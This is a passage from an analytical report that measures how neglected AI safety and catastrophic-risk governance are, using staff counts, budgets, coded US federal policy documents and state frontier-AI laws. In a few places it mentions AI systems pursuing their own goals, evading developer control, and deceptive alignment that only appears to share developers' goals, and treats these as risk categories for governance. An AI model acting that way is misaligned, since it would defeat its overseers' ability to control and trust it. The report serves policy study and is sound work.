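How the five broad organisations are counted changes the score by only 0.2 points. Doubling the whole list to allow for missing people changes it by 0.6. Hilton gave a similar reason for spending only about two days on the 2023 estimate: raising the total from 300 to 400 was a large proportional change, but the field was highly neglected either way. That increase changes the score by a quarter of a point.

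Counting money gives about the same score as counting staff. A budget of $100 million scores 6, so $120 million in philanthropic funding scores 5.8, close to the 5.9 for McAleese's 1,100 people. Adding the UK institute's £66 million, or about $86 million at 1.30 dollars to the pound, lowers the score to 5.4. 80,000 Hours advises using whichever measure gives the lowest score, since most of the resources are of the kind it counts.

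These scores are good enough for comparing AI safety with global health, because no plausible correction to the headcount would close the more than thousandfold gap between them. They are much less useful for comparing AI governance with another small cause, such as biosecurity policy, because the inclusion rules alone can produce a threefold difference, which could reverse the ranking.

### Shares with different denominators

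By McAleese's numbers, governance made up 25% of AI safety staff in 2022 (100 of 400) and 45% in 2025 (500 of 1,100). On these numbers, governance has become less neglected both in absolute terms and as a share of AI safety staff. A donor choosing between governance and other AI safety work would have less reason than before to favour governance, unless it has also become more important.

Most people in the field worry about its size relative to AI development. One of McAleese's readers pointed out that technical safety staff were growing by 21% a year, while the work of making AI more capable seemed to be growing by 30–40%. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and a rough doubling in the number of machine-learning papers every two years. If those rates held for five years, technical safety staff would grow 2.6 times while their number relative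 to AI development fell by 30–52%, the same pattern as in the invented field.

How the ratio of governance staff to AI development changed between 2022 and 2025 depends on the 2022 baseline. The table shows the change each baseline would imply.

| Growth in governance staff | If AI development grew 30% a year | If it grew 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (100 to 500) | Ratio up 128% | Ratio up 82% |
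| 2.2 times (30% a year) | No change | Down 20% |
| 1.7 times (294 to 489) | Down 24% | Down 39% |

The available data can't show, even roughly, whether governance has kept pace with AI development, because a baseline error that hardly matters on the crowdedness scale can make a rising share look like a falling one, or the reverse. Claiming that the share has fallen therefore requires better data than claiming that the total is low.

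The size of the share is easier to judge than its trend. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson 2026), a newspaper column, says the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" and that investment in their work looks tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems. For the wider workforce, CSET counted about 1.6 million job postings for AI developers in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026. A count of 489 governance staff is 0.03% of that number. This isn't a true share, since postings over sixteen years are not people employed today, but a better denominator would hardly make it large.

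British public spending offers several denominators for the same institute:

- The extra £120 million is 29% of the £415 million for security in the October package, and 19% of the £621 million that EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts across all its listed items.
- UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026). The Institute's existing £66 million a year is equivalent to about 17% of that.
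- It is equivalent to 0.7% of UKRI's whole research and development budget, which Computer Weekly gives as £9.22 billion.

A campaigner could call the Institute well funded by citing 29% or badly underfunded by citing 0.7%, but its marginal return is the same either way. The first two figures are relevant to a minister dividing money between AI safety and other AI programmes, although the minister would also need to judge what each programme is worth.

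None of these sources includes a count of everyone who works on AI policy, from copyright lawyers to school advisers. The most common version of the argument from shares uses that count as its denominator. Without it, there are no measured staffing shares to compare with the 10% and 5% in the invented field.

### Comparisons with other efforts

Some comparisons are with other causes rather than with a total. Qureshi notes that the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization over 8,000. A reader of McAleese's census cited official estimates of 690,900 full-time green jobs in the UK and 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide, both for 2023. Another reader replied that these are mostly not research jobs. Installing solar panels is work that climate policy was meant to bring about, so a fairer comparison would be with people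 who study climate policy or campaign for it.

McAleese looked instead at past projects with a definite technical goal. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, the ITER fusion experiment has about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and about 3,000 researchers work on site at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The largest project was the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and the smallest was the discovery of the law of gravitation, by Newton alone. The figures are rough because McAleese obtained them from ChatGPT with web search. Based on them, McAleese suggested that a few thousand talented people might be enough.

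This is an attempt to measure need, which headcounts usually leave out. A reader of Hilton's estimate had asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. If 3,000 people are needed, McAleese's 1,100 would cover 37% of the need, and 80,000 Hours' "few thousand" might already cover all of it. But someone replying to McAleese argued that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, so the target should be well above the minimum. The modern examples are also all scientific or engineering projects, so they are weak evidence of how many people it takes to pass and enforce laws in dozens of countries, some of them against organised opposition.

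### A third of the budget

The best-known target for AI safety is a share of research spending. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The target is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes ethical use, and it applies to research budgets rather than policy staff.

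A third of UKRI's commitment would be about £133 million a year, twice the AI Security Institute's present budget. This suggests the proposal is demanding even for a government that spends more on AI safety than most. The £133 million is not a measured shortfall, though, because the Institute has its own funding and some of UKRI's AI projects may already qualify.

A target set as a share of research spending has a practical advantage over a fixed number of people. If AI developers double their research, the required safety spending doubles too, without anyone having to estimate the new level of danger. That makes sense if the need for safety work grows in proportion to AI research. The logarithmic model gives another possible justification, since the best share in that model doesn't depend on the size of the budget. That share would be one-third if safety deserved half as much weight as all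 the other research.

The weights are hard to choose. A company earns money from more capable models and bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will probably give safety less weight than society would want. Bengio and colleagues' proposal of a third is a reasonable response to that incentive, but the incentive is not a reason to choose a third over a fifth or a half.

The target also measures safety's share of a budget, not the amount of safety work. A company that spends $10 million of a $100 million research budget on safety could reach one-third by moving about $23 million from other research to safety. It could also reach one-third by leaving safety at $10 million and cutting other research from $90 million to $20 million. That cut might reduce the danger by slowing the company down, but it would add no safety work.

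## What coded policy documents show about share and depth

Researchers have counted AI policy documents and recorded which risks each one covers, though nobody has counted everyone who works on AI policy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed document count, and it assessed 684 US federal documents for 24 risks. On its figures, catastrophic risk could account for 1.5% to 40% of the documents, depending on which risks qualify as catastrophic and whether a brief mention is enough.

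### The 684 documents

The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. Hung and colleagues kept the US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

A "document" in AGORA can be an entire law or one section of it. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, examines the 147 AGORA documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 are parts of the annual defence authorisation acts, and 36 come from 19 other laws. A defence act with twenty separate AI sections can therefore count as twenty documents, while a long statute about AI alone may count as one.

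Many of the 684 documents have little to do with the dangers of AI. One is a section of a flood-forecasting act that makes AI a possible research topic for a National Weather Service fellowship. Another creates an AI training programme for officials who buy goods and services for the government. Nobody would expect either to discuss loss of control, but both count towards the total used to calculate its share.

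Each document gets one of three scores for each risk:

- 1 if it doesn't mention the risk.
- 2 if it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures against it.
- 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

The text has to address the risk itself. A bill that creates an oversight board, for example, doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it describes how such oversight might fail.

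Hung and colleagues derive two measures from these scores. If $N$ is the number of documents, $m$ the number that mention a risk and $g$ the number that score 3 for it, then breadth is $m/N$ and depth is $g/m$. Multiplying them gives the share of all documents with detailed measures:

$$\frac{g}{N} = \frac{m}{N} \times \frac{g}{m}$$

### Which risks count as catastrophic

Three of the 24 risks fit the definition of catastrophic-risk governance fairly well. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is closest to loss of control. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons development, hacking or self-replication. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers people who use AI as a weapon or to make one. The table compares these three with four other risks.

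| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with detailed measures | Depth | Detailed, as a share of all 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% | 5.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% | 7.0% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% | 10.7% |
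| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% | 5.4% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 45% | 2.5% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5% | 0.3% |

Loss of control looks neglected. Sixteen of the 24 risks have more mentions, and only ten documents in six years set out detailed measures against it. By contrast, more documents mention AI-made weapons than discrimination, a risk that critics often say is crowded out by talk of extinction. Weapons and mass harm also rank third among all the risks in depth. Across the 24 risks, about 30% of mentions come with detailed measures. Loss of control is slightly below that average, and dangerous capabilities are slightly above it.

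Measuring depth matters most for risks that appear in the same number of documents. Loss of control, toxic content and environmental harm each appear in 38, so counting mentions would make them look equally neglected, but the number of documents with detailed measures on each ranges from 2 to 17.

A broader definition of catastrophe makes the answer vary even more. 80,000 Hours' list of dangers also includes a few people using AI to seize lasting power, and a race for AI that starts a war. The closest category to seizing power is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which 21 documents mention and only one treats in detail. The closest to a race that starts a war is "competitive dynamics", which 251 documents mention and 41 treat in detail. Neither category is a good match, because the first is partly about inequality and the second is about developers and states rushing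 out unsafe systems, which needn't lead to war. But an analyst who included competition could say that at least 37% of federal AI documents mention a catastrophic risk.

The weapons category may also be too broad. It includes lethal autonomous weapons and ordinary malware, and much of the corpus is about defence. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that enacted provisions on harm to infrastructure include threat assessments of drone swarms, while one provision on safety calls for a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks. The biological review clearly belongs in a count of catastrophic-risk governance, but the drone assessments might not.

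These counts overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the number of documents. The average document mentions 3.8 of the 24 risks, and a bill about AI-designed pathogens could easily count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If every document that mentions loss of control or weapons also mentions dangerous capabilities, 123 documents mention at least one of the three risks. If no document mentions more than one of the three, 273 do. The share is therefore between 18% and 40%. For detailed measures, the range is 48 to 98 documents, or 7% to 14%.

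Overlap also means that breadth isn't a share of a fixed total. If a senator adds a paragraph on copyright to a bill about loss of control, the breadth of loss of control stays the same. If the senator puts that paragraph in a separate bill instead, the breadth of loss of control falls, although Congress gives each subject as much attention as in the first case.

### What the counts leave out

Hung and colleagues describe their subject as "documentary attention", partly because they mix proposals with enacted law. In their data, a bill that died in committee counts as much as a major executive order. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, summarises an April 2026 analysis of more than 1,000 documents from the wider AGORA archive. In that analysis, 44% of the texts written as binding law had taken effect, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals.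 If 44% also held for the ten documents with detailed measures against loss of control, about four would be in force. The number could be lower, since much of what Congress enacts on AI is defence legislation.

AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. This probably affects the counts for some risks more than others. Laws against hacking and biological weapons apply whether or not the offender uses AI, so the counts understate how much law already addresses those dangers. It's harder to think of a general law that covers an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. The archive may also lack some national security documents because they are classified.

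Hung and colleagues stress that the amount of coverage a document gives a topic doesn't show whether that coverage is adequate. A detailed measure may be unworkable, and a short text may be deliberately flexible. They also found documents that require officials to draw up a plan for managing security flaws but give no criteria for judging it. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that most of the 147 enacted documents commission studies, fund AI work, call for assessments or bring people together, while very few set performance requirements for AI systems.

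The number of documents also cannot replace the number of people in the $1/R$ term, because documents are mostly what those people produce. Adding researchers can increase what the field achieves, but ten bills with the same clause may achieve no more than one bill that passes. The document count is also cumulative, so it still includes a failed bill from 2021, while a headcount no longer includes a lawyer who left the field that year.

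### How well a language model reads law

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, worked with CSET to code the archive, using a language model to assign the scores. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the rest.

Six documents are too few to check a rare category. If 5.6% of documents mention loss of control, six documents drawn at random have about a 70% chance of including none that do. The pilot may therefore have shown very little about how well the model recognises this risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that a larger validation study was still under way and that the team was using spot-checks in the meantime.

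The known errors mostly make the counts too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model tends to record coverage that isn't there when a text contains governance language, and advises treating the scores as broad patterns. In an earlier version of its map, the Initiative said the model classified "governance failure" too poorly to justify ranking it among the most covered risks. The team has since replaced the five-point scale with a three-point one and changed the instructions to make the model less overconfident. Governance failure still comes second in Hung and colleagues' count, with 267 mentions.

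False positives distort the counts for rare risks most. Suppose the model wrongly finds a risk in 2% of the documents that don't mention it, and never misses a real mention. Then about 13 of the 38 mentions of loss of control would be false, but only about 7 of the 332 mentions of security flaws. The true breadth of loss of control would be 3.6% instead of 5.6%. Its depth is just as sensitive to coding errors, because moving five documents into the detailed group would raise it from 26% to 39%, and moving five out would lower it to 13%.

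These errors could make loss of control look better covered than it is, but they are unlikely to change whether it ranks above or below security flaws. The order of dangerous capabilities (123) and weapons (112) is much less certain.

### Whether the share has fallen

Within a single set of documents, each risk's share is its count divided by the same number, here 684, so ranking the risks by share or by total gives the same order. The two rankings can differ only in comparisons between sets of different sizes, such as the documents from two different years.

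Hung and colleagues combine six years of documents and give no counts by year, so their total of 38 documents out of 684 mentioning loss of control is consistent with very different trends. In one invented example, 10 of the first 100 documents mention it and 28 of the next 584 do, so the number per period nearly triples while the share falls from 10% to 4.8%. In another, 4 of the first 300 mention it and 34 of the next 384 do, so both the number and the share rise.

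Related sources don't fill the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes growing legislative activity on AI at every level, with a record number of AI bills passed by US states, but also a shift towards deregulation in federal policy. That suggests the denominator, the total amount of AI policy, is growing, at least in the states, but it doesn't show what happened to catastrophic risk. The denominator may not grow smoothly either, since the Emerging Technology Observatory found that the defence act for the 2023 fiscal year supplied more of its AI documents than any other year's defence act.

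A yearly series can show whether share and number grow at different rates. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), 28 of 1,007 company annual reports mentioned a risk from AI in 2020, compared with 643 of 1,561 in 2025. The share rose about 15-fold and the number about 23-fold. If the share had stayed at its 2020 level, the larger set of reports would still have raised the number from 28 to about 43. These are company disclosures about AI risk in general, so they don't show whether attention to catastrophic risk rose or fell in federal policy.

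AGORA records when each document was proposed or enacted, so a researcher could count the federal documents for each year, adjusting for the defence acts.

### Why 21 prominent documents give another ranking

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a much smaller study, put catastrophic risk near the top. It scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks. A risk scored 0 if the text didn't mention it, 1 if the text only mentioned it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, such as penalties or audits. The average across all 609 pairs of text and risk was 0.64 out of 3.

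Franklin grouped the risks into eight domains:

| Domain | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and epistemic | 0.62 |
| Operational and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

Alignment and control, the domain closest to loss of control, ranks first, but its average score is barely above the score for a mention. When Franklin scored each text on whole domains instead of single risks, 58% of the 168 scores were 0 and only 2% (three or four) were 3. Almost all the 3s were in two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

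The first three levels of Franklin's scale roughly match the three used for the federal documents. Scoring no mention as 0, a brief mention as 1 and detailed measures as 2 gives a federal average of 0.07 for AI pursuing its own goals and 0.24 for dangerous capabilities. Even security flaws, the highest-scoring risk, average 0.59.

The choice of documents probably explains most of the difference. Franklin picked texts for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most capable AI. They include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety, and the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. Hung and colleagues, by contrast, included the weather fellowship. Selecting texts for their relevance to advanced AI almost inevitably raises the score for its risks. The categories differ too. Franklin links alignment to routine company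 practices such as safety tests and disclosure, which makes the category broader than one about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

Company policies also raise the scores, because AI developers write at length about dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each score 2.3 for alignment and control and 2.3 for security and conflict. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scores 2.0 for security and conflict. The EU AI Act scores 1.3 for alignment and control and 0.5 for security and conflict.

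Company policies explain only a small part of the lead for alignment and control. Without the Anthropic and DeepMind policies, the domain's average falls from 1.04 to 0.91, which is still the highest of the eight domains. Company policies do explain much of the apparent attention to security and conflict, whose average falls from 0.73 to 0.49 without all three company policies.

The scores also depend on one person's judgement. Franklin chose the texts, drew up the scale and gave the scores, then published the excerpts and reasoning so that others could object. An isolated mistake would hardly change a domain's average, but routinely counting general safety language as coverage of alignment would. A domain can also have a good average when some of its risks are barely covered. Checks for deceptive alignment, where an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, were among eleven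 risks with almost no coverage in any of the 21 texts.

Franklin uses the scores to argue that the least covered areas, which include economic and social harms, offer policymakers the highest marginal return. By that reasoning, alignment should be one of the last places to add effort. But in the logarithmic model, the return also depends on a problem's weight, $w$, which coverage scores don't measure. Franklin explains the low scores by saying that these harms need coordinated action by labour ministries, education systems and welfare agencies, through institutions that don't yet exist. That may be a good reason to start building the institutions, but it also suggests that progress would be slow and expensive, which would lower the return on the next person's work.

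## Bills, statutes and legal force

US states introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and only two of the laws they passed that year put duties on AI developers because of catastrophic risk. A third followed in 2026. These three laws are a tiny share of state AI legislation, but they apply to the companies that build the most capable models. Counting bills and laws therefore gives a very different result from counting those companies' legal duties.

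### How many AI bills there are

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, had counted 1,561 for 2026 by March of that year (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026*, 2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published when most legislatures were finishing for the year, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

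Some of the growth may come from reintroduced bills. In 21 states, bills that failed in 2025 expired at the end of the year and their sponsors had to reintroduce them in 2026, so an unchanged bill could count in both years.

Other trackers give much lower numbers. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had counted just over 800 bills for 2026 by 20 March, about half of MultiState's figure for the same month. For bills aimed at the private sector, IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives NCSL totals of 86 in 2023 and 589 in 2025. The lowest total for 2025 is 210, from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025).

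The totals differ mainly because the trackers serve different purposes. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items for AI education. Gluck and colleagues looked for bills that could affect companies that develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education.

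The share of bills about catastrophic risk also depends on the tracker. Gluck and colleagues' chart puts 2.9% of bills under frontier or foundation models and 5.4% under AI safety. These percentages fit whole numbers of bills only if the chart has about 239 entries instead of 210, perhaps because some bills appear twice. That would mean seven frontier bills and 13 safety bills. The same seven would be 0.6% of MultiState's 1,208 bills, and all 20 would be 1.7%.

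The safety category is probably broader than catastrophic risk. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds only "a handful" of bills on catastrophic harms in each session. If there were five such bills every year, their share of MultiState's totals would have fallen from 0.8% in 2024 to 0.3% by March 2026. Over the same period, the number of frontier AI laws rose from zero to two, and it reached three in July 2026.

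A bill's title can also mislead people who are counting bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish certain safety documents. The bill concerns catastrophic risk, but many people who want stronger rules would oppose it, so a comparison of bills for and against such rules might have to count it as against.

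### Three state laws and the EU AI Act

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December after agreeing with legislators to change it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

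All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that Illinois covers.

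The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
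- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This covers most of what this report means by catastrophic-risk governance, including loss of control, but leaves out the risks that a small group uses AI to seize lasting power or that a race for AI ends in war.

Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The table shows where the laws differ and adds the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

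| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Harm threshold | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | No fixed number |
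| Distinctive duties | Protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure of ownership | Both of these, plus a yearly independent audit | Testing models, reducing systemic risks and securing models against theft |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
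| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Of the state laws, only California's is in effect in December 2026. The EU's duties also apply, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

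The EU rules are stronger on paper than the three states' laws. Their computing-power threshold is a tenth as high, and they have no revenue test. A company with annual turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, though the unit that would do this work has only about 40 staff.

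None of the state laws lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous. New York's originally banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such ban. The maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A count of statutes would record one law before and after these changes, or two after them if it treated the amendment as a separate law.

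Some duties in the statutes also lack penalties. Developers below the revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new frontier models, but in all three states the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers. An attorney general might find another way to act against a smaller company, but a coder who recorded these duties as enforceable would be relying on that possibility.

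### What a third law on the same template adds

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law five days later. With that law included, three of the 269 laws, or 1.1%, are about frontier AI. By comparison, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 alone.

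The count of three frontier AI laws is open to dispute, because Connecticut's SB 5 would be a fourth under a literal definition. It contains one part of the template, a requirement that frontier developers let employees report dangers anonymously, which IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* describes. It does not require developers to publish frameworks or report incidents to the state.

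Counting duties instead of statutes is one way to avoid giving copies too much credit. A duty counts if any US authority can enforce it against the leading developers. Before SB 53, almost none of the state duties in the table met this test. SB 53 created enforceable duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. New York will cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and require disclosure of ownership. Illinois will add yearly audits. By this count, most of the increase came from California's law, and a state that copied it without additions would add nothing.

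Even SB 53 changed company behaviour less than its list of duties suggests. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law mainly made this practice compulsory, standardised it, and introduced penalties for companies that break their published commitments or make misleading statements about them.

Counting duties overcorrects, though, because it ignores how likely anyone is to enforce them. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. Suppose each attorney general has a 30% chance of pursuing a serious violation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one acts is 30% with one law, 51% with two and 66% with three. The third law adds about half as much as the first, which is still a lot for a near-copy. If all three offices depend on the same evidence and make the same decision, the third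 law adds nothing.

Penalties also add up across states, so a developer that failed to report the same incident in all three could face $3 million for first violations and $7 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so publicity may deter violations more than the fines do. New York and Illinois can also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so enforcement depends less on the state budget.

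Illinois's most substantial addition is its audits, but they mainly test whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out to Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards. Both criticisms seem fair, but an auditor with access to unredacted documents can catch a company that claims to run tests it doesn't run, which perhaps nobody outside the company can do now.

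The political effect is harder to measure. Illinois's House passed the bill unanimously, only five senators voted against it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Legislators told Dougherty that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have become a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models both in those states and elsewhere. Having a third state with such a law makes the standard harder to dismiss as peculiar to California.

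In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a press release from a technology trade association, Jones (2026) warns that inconsistent state rules raise compliance costs and create legal uncertainty. This objection is stronger against chatbot laws, which vary a good deal, than against three frontier laws with nearly identical definitions. But it gives Congress a reason to replace all of these laws, and a weak federal replacement could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

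An executive order of December 2025 put pressure on the states by creating a task force to challenge their AI laws in court and raising the possibility of withholding broadband funds. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months later, states were still passing AI laws while Congress had stalled. Brennen finds no obvious pattern in which states were deterred, though fewer states had enacted AI laws by July 2026 than by July 2025. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so it could lose its force without being amended.

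For someone choosing where to work, the laws' effect on the value of further effort matters more than their use as a measure of crowding. Three laws on one template reduce the value of persuading a fourth state to copy it. They probably increase the value of training auditors, helping attorneys general understand incident reports and opposing federal pre-emption, none of which would have had much point in 2024.

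### Federal coercion and federal text

The strongest federal intervention of 2026 produced little text to count. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

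Someone coding the executive order would record it as a voluntary measure. An archive of AI documents might omit the withdrawal, especially if it excludes general export-control law. Yet for 19 days the Commerce Department did something that none of the three state laws permits.

It is less clear whether this was catastrophic-risk governance. Brennen says the restrictions on new models rest on national-security grounds, which could mean fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks or simply of foreign access to American technology. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were keeping details of the framework from the public. Developers can't easily prepare for a test whose criteria are secret, and a later administration could abandon the practice without repealing a law. The intervention is evidence that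 the government can stop a dangerous model, but much weaker evidence that it will do so reliably.

The September accord was also voluntary, but it set deadlines. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any, although the two kinds of audit may differ in scope.

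A strict test of legal force would give the accord a score of zero. That seems too low, since companies that had seen the government take a competitor's models off the market in June had reason to think that refusing could be expensive. But a commitment backed only by such pressure is easy to drop once the pressure eases.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). Measures this detailed would probably earn the top score for loss of control on the three-point scale that Hung and colleagues used for federal documents. But Congress hasn't passed the bill, so it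 has no legal force.

The bill has the most detailed safety measures but has required the least of companies, and the reverse is true of the export-control action. Document counts are therefore a poor guide to current federal control over frontier AI, though they may still show what legislators are willing to propose. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

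### How non-binding texts become binding

SB 53 is the best evidence that texts without legal force deserve some weight. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. The report had no legal force, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill is meant to implement the report's recommendations. The bill's central duty came from the companies' own voluntary frameworks. New York's legislature then adopted nearly the same findings and definitions, and Illinois followed.

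A count of binding law would have recorded nothing from this work in 2024. It would have missed the progress made in SB 1047 and the company frameworks, which already contained much of what the later statutes required.

The statutes can also make other documents binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so what was once only company policy becomes enforceable. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California and Illinois can designate a federal guidance document that meets certain conditions as an alternative way to comply. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the guidance violates state law, even if the guidance had no legal force of its own.

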